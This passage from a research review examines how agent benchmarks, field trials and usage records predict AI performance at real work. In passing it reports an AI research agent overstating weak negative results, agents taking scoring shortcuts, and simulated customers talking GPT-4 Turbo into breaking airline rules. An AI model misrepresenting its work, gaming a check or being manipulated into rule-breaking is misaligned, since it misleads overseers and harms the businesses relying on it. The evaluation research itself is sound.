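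| Chance of meeting each criterion | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full passes with 4 criteria | 41% | 66% | 81% | 96% |
| Full passes with 20 criteria | 1% | 12% | 36% | 82% |

Surge AI's GDP.pdf benchmark has 100 professional tasks that involve reading complex PDF files. GPT-5.5 met 76.76% of the criteria on average but passed only 25% of the tasks in full. If each task had five criteria and the model had an independent 76.76% chance of meeting each one, it would pass about 27% of the tasks.

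A model's results on the criteria within a task aren't independent. On APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria on average, and tasks have about four criteria each. If these results were independent, the model would pass only about 2% of the tasks in full, but it passed 24%. It therefore gets some tasks almost entirely right and others almost entirely wrong. Some tasks also have only one criterion, which makes a full pass easier.

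Whether the strict rule is fair depends on the criteria. Vidgen and colleagues included only elements they considered essential, and a merger agreement missing an essential clause isn't finished. FrontierCode treats its blockers the same way. But a draft that meets 19 of 20 criteria can still save a lot of work, especially if the missing item is easy to spot. The full-pass rate measures how often a company can use the work without changes, while the average share of criteria met is a better guide to how useful the drafts are.

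Most people might also fall short of a perfect score. A professional who independently meets each of a task's 20 criteria 97% of the time would fully pass only 54% of tasks. So a model that fully passes 50% of tasks could be close to human level, but that rate alone isn't enough to tell.

The rule also magnifies grading errors. In one test, the language model that grades APEX-Agents wrongly rejected 1.9% of the criteria that experts considered met. If these errors were independent, it would fail about 7% of fully correct answers on tasks with four criteria, and about 17% on tasks with ten. The real rate may be lower, because the grader made no mistakes on the experts' 480 reference answers. The grader is Gemini 3 Flash, which also had the highest score when the benchmark launched. Vidgen and colleagues found no clear sign that it favoured its own work, but their check covered only 84 criteria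 from its answers.

Human grading has its own weaknesses. GDPval's experts agreed with one another on 71% of comparisons. Reviewers for the Remote Labor Index agreed more than 94% of the time, but when almost every project fails, reviewers would often agree by chance. Two reviewers who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree on about 95% of them.

### How representative the tasks are

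Scale AI, which built the Remote Labor Index with the Center for AI Safety, says that freelance projects represent "a true distribution of complete, self-contained, economically valuable tasks". The index's projects match a random sample of Upwork jobs in average length, but the claim is much weaker for the types of work they cover.

The researchers judged 43 of Upwork's 64 categories of work suitable for a benchmark, and the final set covers 23. They left out work that needs physical labour, contact with other people or a long wait to see the result, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out back-end software development, because reviewers couldn't easily judge it on their web platform. The freelancers then chose which past projects to offer, and the researchers kept fewer than half of the 550 collected. Freelance jobs are also more self-contained than most salaried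 work, since a client has to explain them to an outsider.

Other benchmarks have similar gaps. GDPval leaves out work that depends on conversations between people, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers and found that they spent only 47% of their time on the core activities of their jobs, so even a perfect sample of core tasks would represent less than half of their working week. The rest of their time went on meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time.

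Requiring a checkable result sometimes changes the task. In the guidelines for Agents' Last Exam, Sun and colleagues call "Design an RPG game with monsters" an unsuitable task because it has no objective target. Their improved version asks the agent to reproduce an existing game, so that a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. The agent still has to use game-making software, but it no longer has to decide what would make a good game.

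These choices probably make the benchmarks easier than the work they come from, but another kind of selection makes them harder. Experts writing tasks for APEX-Agents could try drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise them in response. If a model passed half of the first drafts, and the experts reworked two-thirds of the ones it passed until it failed them, its score would fall from 50% to 17%, although it could still do half of the original tasks. Vidgen and colleagues don't report how much this process lowered the scores, so a low score on APEX-Agents isn't a direct estimate of how often agents fail at ordinary professional work.

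The number of workplaces a benchmark draws on also matters, as the number of projects did for SWE-bench Verified, which has twelve. AA-Briefcase's 91 tasks come from only four projects, so its results may not predict performance on work at another company.

The makers' business interests are another reason for caution. OpenAI tests its own models on GDPval, although the original paper ranked a competitor's model first. Mercor, which published APEX-Agents, recruits experts for AI work, and Scale AI and Surge AI sell training data to AI developers. A benchmark on which models do badly can help these companies argue that developers need more expert data. This doesn't make their results wrong, but independent researchers should be able to check the tasks and the grading. Vidgen and colleagues released all of their tasks, files and rubrics, which makes such checks possible but also lets developers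 train on them. Sun and colleagues released only about a tenth of their tasks, and ten of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index are public. Records of what people ask AI systems to do would provide a separate check on which tasks are in demand.

### How quickly low scores can rise

Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that the best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 achieved the latest result. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, and the best result before these three models was 4.17%. With about 230 projects, the 95% margin of error for Fable 5 is roughly five percentage points, so the increase is much larger than chance would explain.

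Better models may not account for the whole increase. The makers write in their announcement, reposted by Human Progress as *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, that they paired the newer models with stronger scaffolding. To separate the two effects, they would have to run an older model with the new scaffolding.

As the success rate rose from 2.5% to about 16% in nine months, the odds of success rose roughly seven and a half times, from about 1 to 39 to about 1 to 5. If the odds rose by the same factor again, the success rate would reach about 59%. Two points don't establish a trend, and the remaining projects may be harder for reasons that better models won't soon overcome. But given how quickly the odds rose, a success rate of 2.5%, or even 16%, is a poor basis for assuming that models will remain unable to do a type of work for years.

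Full-pass rates can rise even more suddenly. If a task has 20 independent criteria, a model that improves from 80% to 90% on each raises its full-pass rate from 1% to 12%, and reaching 95% raises it to 36%. A forecaster who watches only full passes would see almost none of the progress up to 80%. On the hardest part of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software had no full passes but an average score of 11.2%. Changes in that average could show whether models are getting closer to finishing such projects before any model completes one.

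## Field experiments and records of systems in use

Most benchmarks of paid work test an AI system working alone. In a workplace, a person decides what to ask the system and judges its answer, and colleagues then review the result or build on it. Field studies measure outcomes in that setting, so they depend less on the assumption that a benchmark's tasks and wording resemble real ones. However, the system's ability, the users' skill and the organisation around them all affect the outcome, and a disappointing result doesn't show which was responsible.

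Most trials measure how much better people do with the system than without it, rather than the system's own success rate. Suppose a model can complete 90% of some set of tasks. A trial may find no benefit if people also complete 90% without help, and little benefit if they complete only 30% without help but can't tell the model's good answers from its bad ones. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need results on the same tasks for the model alone, for people alone, and for people with the model.

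### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) collected all three. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home has symptoms and must decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions for each scenario. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to work through up to two scenarios each, choose a course of action, and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any method they normally would at home, such as a web search.

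Given the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group's result.

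The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of the conversations, well below their results with the full text. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users left important details out of their first message, and only seven of them supplied more later. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, roughly half or more of the users left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

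This gap comes mainly from the setting, and part of it resembles the loss from shorter requests in *RealSWE*. A lack of medical knowledge in the models can't explain most of the failures to name a condition. But the users weren't the only cause. A doctor is expected to ask about missing symptoms, so a model that doesn't ask lacks part of the ability the job requires. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

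Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with the results of people using them, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the benchmark while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients did better than the real people, varied less, and gave results that correlated only weakly with theirs. Adding a simulated user to a benchmark therefore doesn't necessarily make it realistic.

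The participants only imagined having the symptoms, and all three models are now old. Users with medical training may also get more from a model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions each worked through 16 cases with a model's help, without being told beforehand that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The help made the physicians more accurate overall, but it also led them to rely on the model when they shouldn't have.

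### Novices in a laboratory

Biology benchmarks have raised the worry that language models could help untrained people acquire dangerous laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the models' usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

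The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so, and the difference was not significant.

That is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

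The results for partial progress were somewhat better. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance.

The causes seem to vary by task. For DNA assembly, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Growing cells depends more on technique, and the models' step-by-step instructions seemed to help. But both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because sterile technique is easier to learn from a video than from text. A model could describe the right procedure and still be of limited use to someone who has never seen it done.

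Hong and colleagues also note that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Better use of the models might have helped, since 40% of the group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. However, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone might not have been enough.

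### Experienced developers on their own projects

Software developers can judge an AI system's work much better than patients or novices can. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial of this kind, with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for contributions.

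The developers listed 246 pieces of work that they wanted to do anyway, averaging two hours each. For each one, a virtual coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers defined the effect as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The times included any changes that the developers made after a colleague's review.

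AI increased the time the developers took, with *S* at +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%). They had expected it to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20%.

Earlier experiments had found large benefits. In one by Peng and colleagues, developers with AI were 56% faster at writing a basic web server in JavaScript, and they could see the tests their code had to pass. Becker and colleagues observe that this task is unlike most software development and probably resembles much of what models see in training. It is close to a pure algorithmic task, so the contrast between the two trials fits the idea that results on such tasks don't carry over to large existing programs. But the trials also used different developers and tools, so the type of task may explain only part of the difference.

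Developers' misjudgments about when to use AI must also explain some of the slowdown. In the AI condition, they could work without AI whenever they expected it not to help. Someone who always knew when AI would save time could hardly have been slower on average for having that choice. These developers evidently used AI on work where it slowed them down, and even after the study they believed it had helped. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards, and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer for the rest.

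METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

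A trial will understate the time AI saves if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI would halve the time on four of them but make no difference to the others. Across all ten tasks, AI would save 20% of the time. If the developer holds back two of the four helpful tasks from the trial, the measured saving will be only 12.5%, and if the developer holds back all four, it will be zero.

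Like many benchmarks, the field trial has a mix of tasks that no longer matches the work people give to AI. METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to accept tasks without AI. The work also became harder to time because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. The small effect in the second trial is therefore poor evidence that the newer systems were weak.

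### A company that tried to double its output

Records of ordinary work avoid the problem of asking people to give up AI, but they lack the protection of random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that the company would double engineering productivity within a year. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer, where a pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review.

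The researchers used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests to compare each developer's monthly output before and after adopting AI. They subtracted the change in output over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that influences everyone equally, such as a busy season, but doesn't correct for developers adopting AI just as a productive period begins.

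Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The researchers' preferred estimate of the increase associated with AI use is smaller, a factor of 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI and kept rising with further use. Two other statistical methods gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods wrongly attribute some of the growth in early 2026 to the passage of time. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The researchers regard the company they studied as a best case because it encouraged AI use and put no limit on spending.

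Adoption also helped more in newer code, raising output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits the slowdown that METR found in mature projects and suggests that an average for "coding" can hide large differences in the mix of tasks. But the newer codebases also use more modern technology, so their age may not be the cause.

The company's review of pull requests also changed during the study. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews took over much of the work. A pull request merged in April 2026 had therefore often passed a less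 demanding check than one merged in early 2025.

There is no clear sign that quality collapsed. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and the typical pull request became larger, which is evidence against developers splitting up their work to reach the target. But the share of reversals doesn't capture code that works but is hard to maintain, a common fault in METR's maintainer reviews. A large effect at this company may overstate what the systems can do, and a small effect elsewhere may understate it.

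### From written code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect of AI through more stages of the work. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. These are the estimated increases for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own:

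| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the versions that developers make available to users, rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, because AI speeds up the writing of code but people still have to review it, combine it with other work and decide what to release.

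Their model describes how easily one input can make up for a shortage of another, using a number called the elasticity of substitution. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. For a single stage of the work, if code *X* and human effort *H* have equal weight and both start at 1, output is

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If the amount of code, *X*, rises to 2.8 and human effort, *H*, stays at 1, output rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited amount of code couldn't raise it above 1.26. With *X* at 2.8, doubling *H* would raise output to 2.27. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the example shows how a very capable coding system could have a small effect on finished software.

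The pattern could also arise without a bottleneck. AI-written code may be longer than it needs to be, and some of the extra commits may add little of value, so output would grow less at each later stage even if reviewers had unlimited time. The estimate of 0.25 comes from a model that attributes the pattern to scarce human effort, so it can't show that this explanation is right. A company could test for a bottleneck by adding reviewers and seeing whether releases catch up.

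Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, by very different amounts across the marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The researchers say they can't tell from their data whether the extra apps are poor or people need more time to discover them. They also couldn't observe software that companies build for their own use.

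AI developers have also begun to publish records of their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's models contribute to its own research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's chart shows increases in every category of research activity since the start of the year.

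This growth in activity neither confirms nor refutes Naam's argument that the time horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks has grown slowly. Researchers can give agents more work, for example by running more of them at once, without any increase in the length of task that agents complete reliably. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly notes that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The intern's success is also limited as evidence, because the intern is defined as working on tasks that people have already chosen and specified.

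### Open-world evaluations

Researchers can test an agent without a user or an organisation by giving it a realistic project and leaving it to work alone. In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues proposed calling such tests "open-world evaluations". Evaluators choose a few long, open-ended tasks instead of hundreds of small, automatically scored ones, and experts study both the results and the records of how the agent worked.

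Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on the research questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agent couldn't look up their findings. The agent received each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional computing power for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as a conference submission.

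The agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent proposed directions close to the original authors' own, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and presented weak negative results as important findings.

The failure seems to have come from the system itself, meaning the model and the software around it. No user withheld information here, and no slow reviewer delayed the work. The agent spent less than half of its model budget and finished both papers with hours to spare, so it didn't run short of resources. To check whether the software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures.

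The agent sent its drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the problems that human experts later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. It had also given up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. These systems could evidently recognise a fault more easily than they could decide what to do about it. Developers who want to train models to avoid such faults can perhaps use AI reviewers to detect them, but they also need a way to reward choosing better experiments.

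These failures involve the mix of tasks and the scoring rule. In benchmarks of AI research, an agent usually has to improve a number that a program can calculate, such as a model's accuracy. The agent handled the engineering in these projects, which is comparable to the benchmark tasks, but did badly at choosing experiments and judging whether the evidence was good enough. This matches METR's finding that models were weaker at designing evaluations than at coding.

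The evidence is still thin. If each project counted only as a success or a failure, two failures would rule out only success rates above about 78%. The low scores and the records of the agent's work add information, but two projects can't represent AI research as a whole. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question.

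Anonymous conference review would avoid that bias, but its decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and report only those that were accepted.

The experiment did not test human researchers under the same conditions. The original authors spent months on their questions, and a good researcher with only six days might also have failed to write an acceptable paper. A follow-up could give the same questions and deadline to researchers who hadn't seen the original papers, and mix their papers with the agent's before review. Comparing the scores would show how much of the agent's low score was due to the deadline.

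## How to argue that a benchmark represents the deployment distribution

Few organisations can run a field experiment before every decision about an AI system. Most start from a published score or a test on their own past work, and then have to justify a forecast based on it. Psychologists' work on validity offers a way to do this.

### A chain of inferences

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) defines validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on a score. He adds that a particular use of a test may need its own evidence that the test is relevant and useful, beyond general evidence about what the test measures.

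*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) treats validation as an argument. The evaluator states how people will interpret and use the score, then sets out the inferences and assumptions that lead from the observed performance to the decision. Kane doesn't count a use as valid if it is vaguely described or relies on a doubtful assumption, so one weak inference can undermine the whole argument.

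For an agent benchmark, the argument needs at least these inferences:

| Inference | Supporting evidence | Possible rebuttals |
|---|---|---|
| From the observed score to the expected score on more tasks of the same kind | Random draws, repeated runs, a margin of error | Most tasks come from a few projects |
| From the expected score to performance in use | Records of real work, expert grading, the same tools and context | The mix of tasks differs; experts reject work that passes; agents used shortcuts that users won't have |
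| From performance in use to a decision | The costs of review, repairs and mistakes | Rare mistakes cost more than the successes save |

In the earlier notation, the argument goes from *s* to *b*, from *b* to *d*, and from *d* to a decision.

In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that psychologists use "validity" for two incompatible concerns, the support for an interpretation of a score and the support for a use of it. For AI benchmarks, this distinction suggests that the benchmark's maker can show what its tasks measure, but the buyer has to justify any decision based on the score, because the maker rarely knows how much harm a mistake would do to a particular buyer.

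An evaluator who only wants a forecast can leave some difficult questions open, such as what "coding ability" is. In Messick's example, a test of subject knowledge that is hard to read underestimates what poor readers know, but if the job also requires reading, the reading difficulty is relevant to predicting their performance. Similarly, badly written tickets might distort a test of pure programming skill, but a team that works from such tickets should keep them in its test.

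### What benchmark makers report

Published benchmarks often lack the evidence needed to infer performance in use from a score. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from conference papers. About half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers intended. Only 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting, 32.4% included a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The makers relied entirely on easily obtained data in 12.3% of cases and partly in another 27.0%.

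These percentages are approximate. When two experts assessed the same paper, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and may miss benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers:

- define the ability they want to measure
- keep unrelated demands, such as strict answer formats, from affecting the score
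- choose a representative sample of tasks
- explain the limits of any data they reuse
- check whether models have seen the tasks in training
- use statistical methods to compare models
- analyse the errors that models make
- justify the benchmark's relevance to real applications.

They suggest that benchmark makers publish their answers in an appendix and give a reason for each item they skip. When they applied these recommendations to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, they judged it generally valid for grade-school mathematics but wanted a clearer case for treating it as a measure of logical reasoning.

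Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote a more technical list, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers task validity (an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability being tested), outcome validity (the grader passes the work only if the agent has completed the task), and reporting. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

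Any evaluator can easily copy one of their checks, which was to test an agent that does nothing. This agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service simulation, which was more than an agent using GPT-4o passed. It did this well because some customers ask for things the airline doesn't allow, and the benchmark accepts an empty response to those requests.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) shows how a benchmark's makers can report against the checklist. The agents under test had no access to the data used for final scoring, and a separate agent calculated the scores. Because the paper also reports its main gap, the lack of a baseline from human researchers, readers know not to treat the scores as a comparison with people.

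The checks on tasks and outcomes mainly help ensure that the score is accurate for the tasks in the benchmark. A benchmark could pass all of them even if every task were a request to reset a password. Someone with other work in mind would still have to show that success on password resets predicts success on that work.

### Stating the claim and the decision

Suppose a software company is deciding whether an agent should attempt every ticket before a developer does. A testable claim about the agent names the system, the work, the conditions and the standard, so "the agent is good at coding" is too vague. The company might instead claim that for more than 25% of the tickets that arrive in the next six months, this version of the agent, with the usual tools and one attempt, will write a patch that its reviewers would merge.

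The 25% threshold is the success rate above which trying the agent first saves time. A ticket takes a developer two hours on average, and reviewing the agent's patch takes half an hour. If developers start over whenever the patch isn't good enough, trying the agent first adds 30 minutes to every ticket and saves 120 minutes each time it succeeds, so it breaks even at 30/120. The company should set this threshold before the test, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the result.

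### Describing the work

The company could describe the deployment distribution using logs of what people ask AI systems to do, surveys of jobs, or its own tickets.

Usage logs are the most direct evidence of demand. The JetBrains messages, for instance, showed demand for explanations and plans, which coding benchmarks barely test. But a log contains only the requests people thought worth making. Suppose staff have 100 easy and 100 hard tasks a month. They give the agent 80 of the easy ones but only 10 of the hard ones, because it often fails at those. Hard tasks are then half the work but only 11% of the log. One job may also appear in a log as several requests, and logs rarely record how much each request matters.

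Job surveys such as O*NET can include work that nobody has yet given to an AI system. But their categories are broad, and the surveys don't show which parts of their work people would hand over.

The company's own tickets are closest to the work in question, though they include only work that somebody wrote down. A sample of closed tickets can also leave out the ones developers abandoned, which may be the hardest. Because developers often add details to a ticket while they work on it, the final text can give the agent information that nobody had at the start. The test should therefore use the text from before work began.

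Each source leaves out different work, so the company can use one to look for gaps in another. If the logs contain many requests to explain old code but the tickets contain none, a test made only of tickets would leave out that kind of work.

### Drawing the tasks

The company closed 5,000 tickets last year, and 4,000 of the fixes came with automatic tests. It draws 1,000 of those 4,000 tickets at random and runs the agent on each.

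A subset of a benchmark's tasks might be enough to estimate the full score. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing that subset. A random subset gives an unbiased estimate. When they ran 20% of the tasks, spreading the subset across categories such as project, type and length was the most accurate method on five of ten benchmarks. For an agent using GPT-5.2 Codex, running 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified gave a success rate within 0.8 percentage points of the full score and cut the cost from $225 to $47.

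That example is favourable, and the study estimated scores on the benchmarks, not success in deployment. The company could use the same approach to choose tickets from its own records. If it takes equal numbers of tickets from categories of different sizes, it has to weight the results by each category's share of the work.

The company should also report what it left out. Its sample represents the 80% of tickets with automatic tests. The other 20% might be mostly design changes and documentation, on which the agent could do much better or much worse.

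### Checking the grader against experts

The agent's patches pass the tests on 700 of the 1,000 tickets. The company's reviewers then grade a random 100 of the patches that passed and a random 50 of those that failed, without knowing which are which. They accept 55 of the passes and 2 of the failures. The estimated share of tickets with an acceptable patch is

0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.385 + 0.012 = 0.397,

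or about 40%. The test score is 30 points too high because false passes make up about 31.5% of all tickets and false failures only 1.2%.

To find the margin of error, let *p* be the pass rate, and let *a* and *c* be the shares of passes and failures that the reviewers accept. If the company runs *N* tickets and reviews *n* passes and *m* failures, the variance of the estimate is approximately

*p*²*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m* + (*a* − *c*)²*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*.

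| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Only 100 passes reviewed | 0.7² × 0.55 × 0.45 / 100 | 0.001213 |
| Only 50 failures reviewed | 0.3² × 0.04 × 0.96 / 50 | 0.000069 |
| Only 1,000 tickets run | 0.51² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000 | 0.000055 |

The total is 0.001337, so the standard error is 3.7 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from roughly 33% to 47%.

About 90% of the variance comes from the reviewed passes. Running the agent on 10,000 tickets instead of 1,000 would reduce the margin of error only from 7.2 points to 7.0. Reviewing 400 passes instead of 100 would reduce it to about 4. The company should therefore spend any extra money on reviewers' time.

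The reviewed failures contribute little to the variance because the reviewers accepted so few of them, but the company couldn't have known this beforehand. Two acceptances in 50 are compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 14%, which would raise the estimate only to about 43%.

The company's reviewers may also be strict. METR corrected for this with its maintainers, but the company can leave the 40% uncorrected, because it wants to predict how these same reviewers will grade the agent's work in deployment. If it wanted to compare the agent with a developer instead, its reviewers would have to grade developers' first drafts in the same way.

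The 40% also applies only to tickets with automatic tests. If the agent failed on all the others, its success rate on the full set would be 0.8 × 0.397, or about 32%. If it succeeded on all of them, the rate would be about 52%. The company can narrow this range without writing tests by having reviewers grade the agent's patches for the other tickets. They could start with a random sample of 50.

### Matching the setting

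The estimate assumes that the agent will work under the same conditions as in the test. If developers normally explain a ticket in conversation but the test gives the agent only the written text, the agent has less information than it would in use, and the estimate will be too low. If the test allows an hour per ticket but the company plans to stop the agent after ten minutes, the estimate will be too high.

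Tools and time limits can greatly affect an agent's score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from earlier evaluations. In some, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. In others, a small gain in efficiency raised an agent's score considerably because the agent could finish before the time limit.

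To check whether a difference matters, the company could run the same 50 tickets under both sets of conditions. It could also let reviewers return rejected patches with comments and measure how many become acceptable on the second attempt. It would then have to add the time spent on comments and extra review to its costs, which would raise the 25% threshold.

### Reading the transcripts

A transcript, or log, is a step-by-step record of an agent's instructions, actions and results. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need to read transcripts because a pass or a failure can have several causes.

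They demonstrate this on τ-bench's airline tasks, where the do-nothing agent had scored so well. The tasks also have faults that lower scores. Kirgis and colleagues examined the transcripts of 13 models and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy. When agents had to succeed in all of five attempts at a task, the average score was 20.8% on all the tasks but 40.0% on the 25 sound ones.

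These figures imply an average of 1.6% on the faulty tasks. The faults probably explain much of the difference, but Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and some of those might have been difficult even without the faults. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to repair the tasks and rerun the agents.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but the transcripts also showed that simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's rules about four times as often. This comparison uses only 13 tasks, but an airline would want to know about it before deployment, since real customers will also try to get refunds that the rules don't allow.

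For a reliable analysis of transcripts, Kirgis and colleagues recommend first choosing the question, then making sure the transcripts contain everything needed to answer it. If a language model labels the transcripts, evaluators should check its labels on examples that weren't used to write its instructions. They should then compare how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. If agents took shortcuts almost only in failed runs, the shortcuts did little to raise the score.

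*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on shortcuts. It defines a benchmark as having protocol validity if an agent can't earn the score without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The protocol is everything that determines the result, including the files and websites the agent can reach, the feedback it receives, and the grading program.

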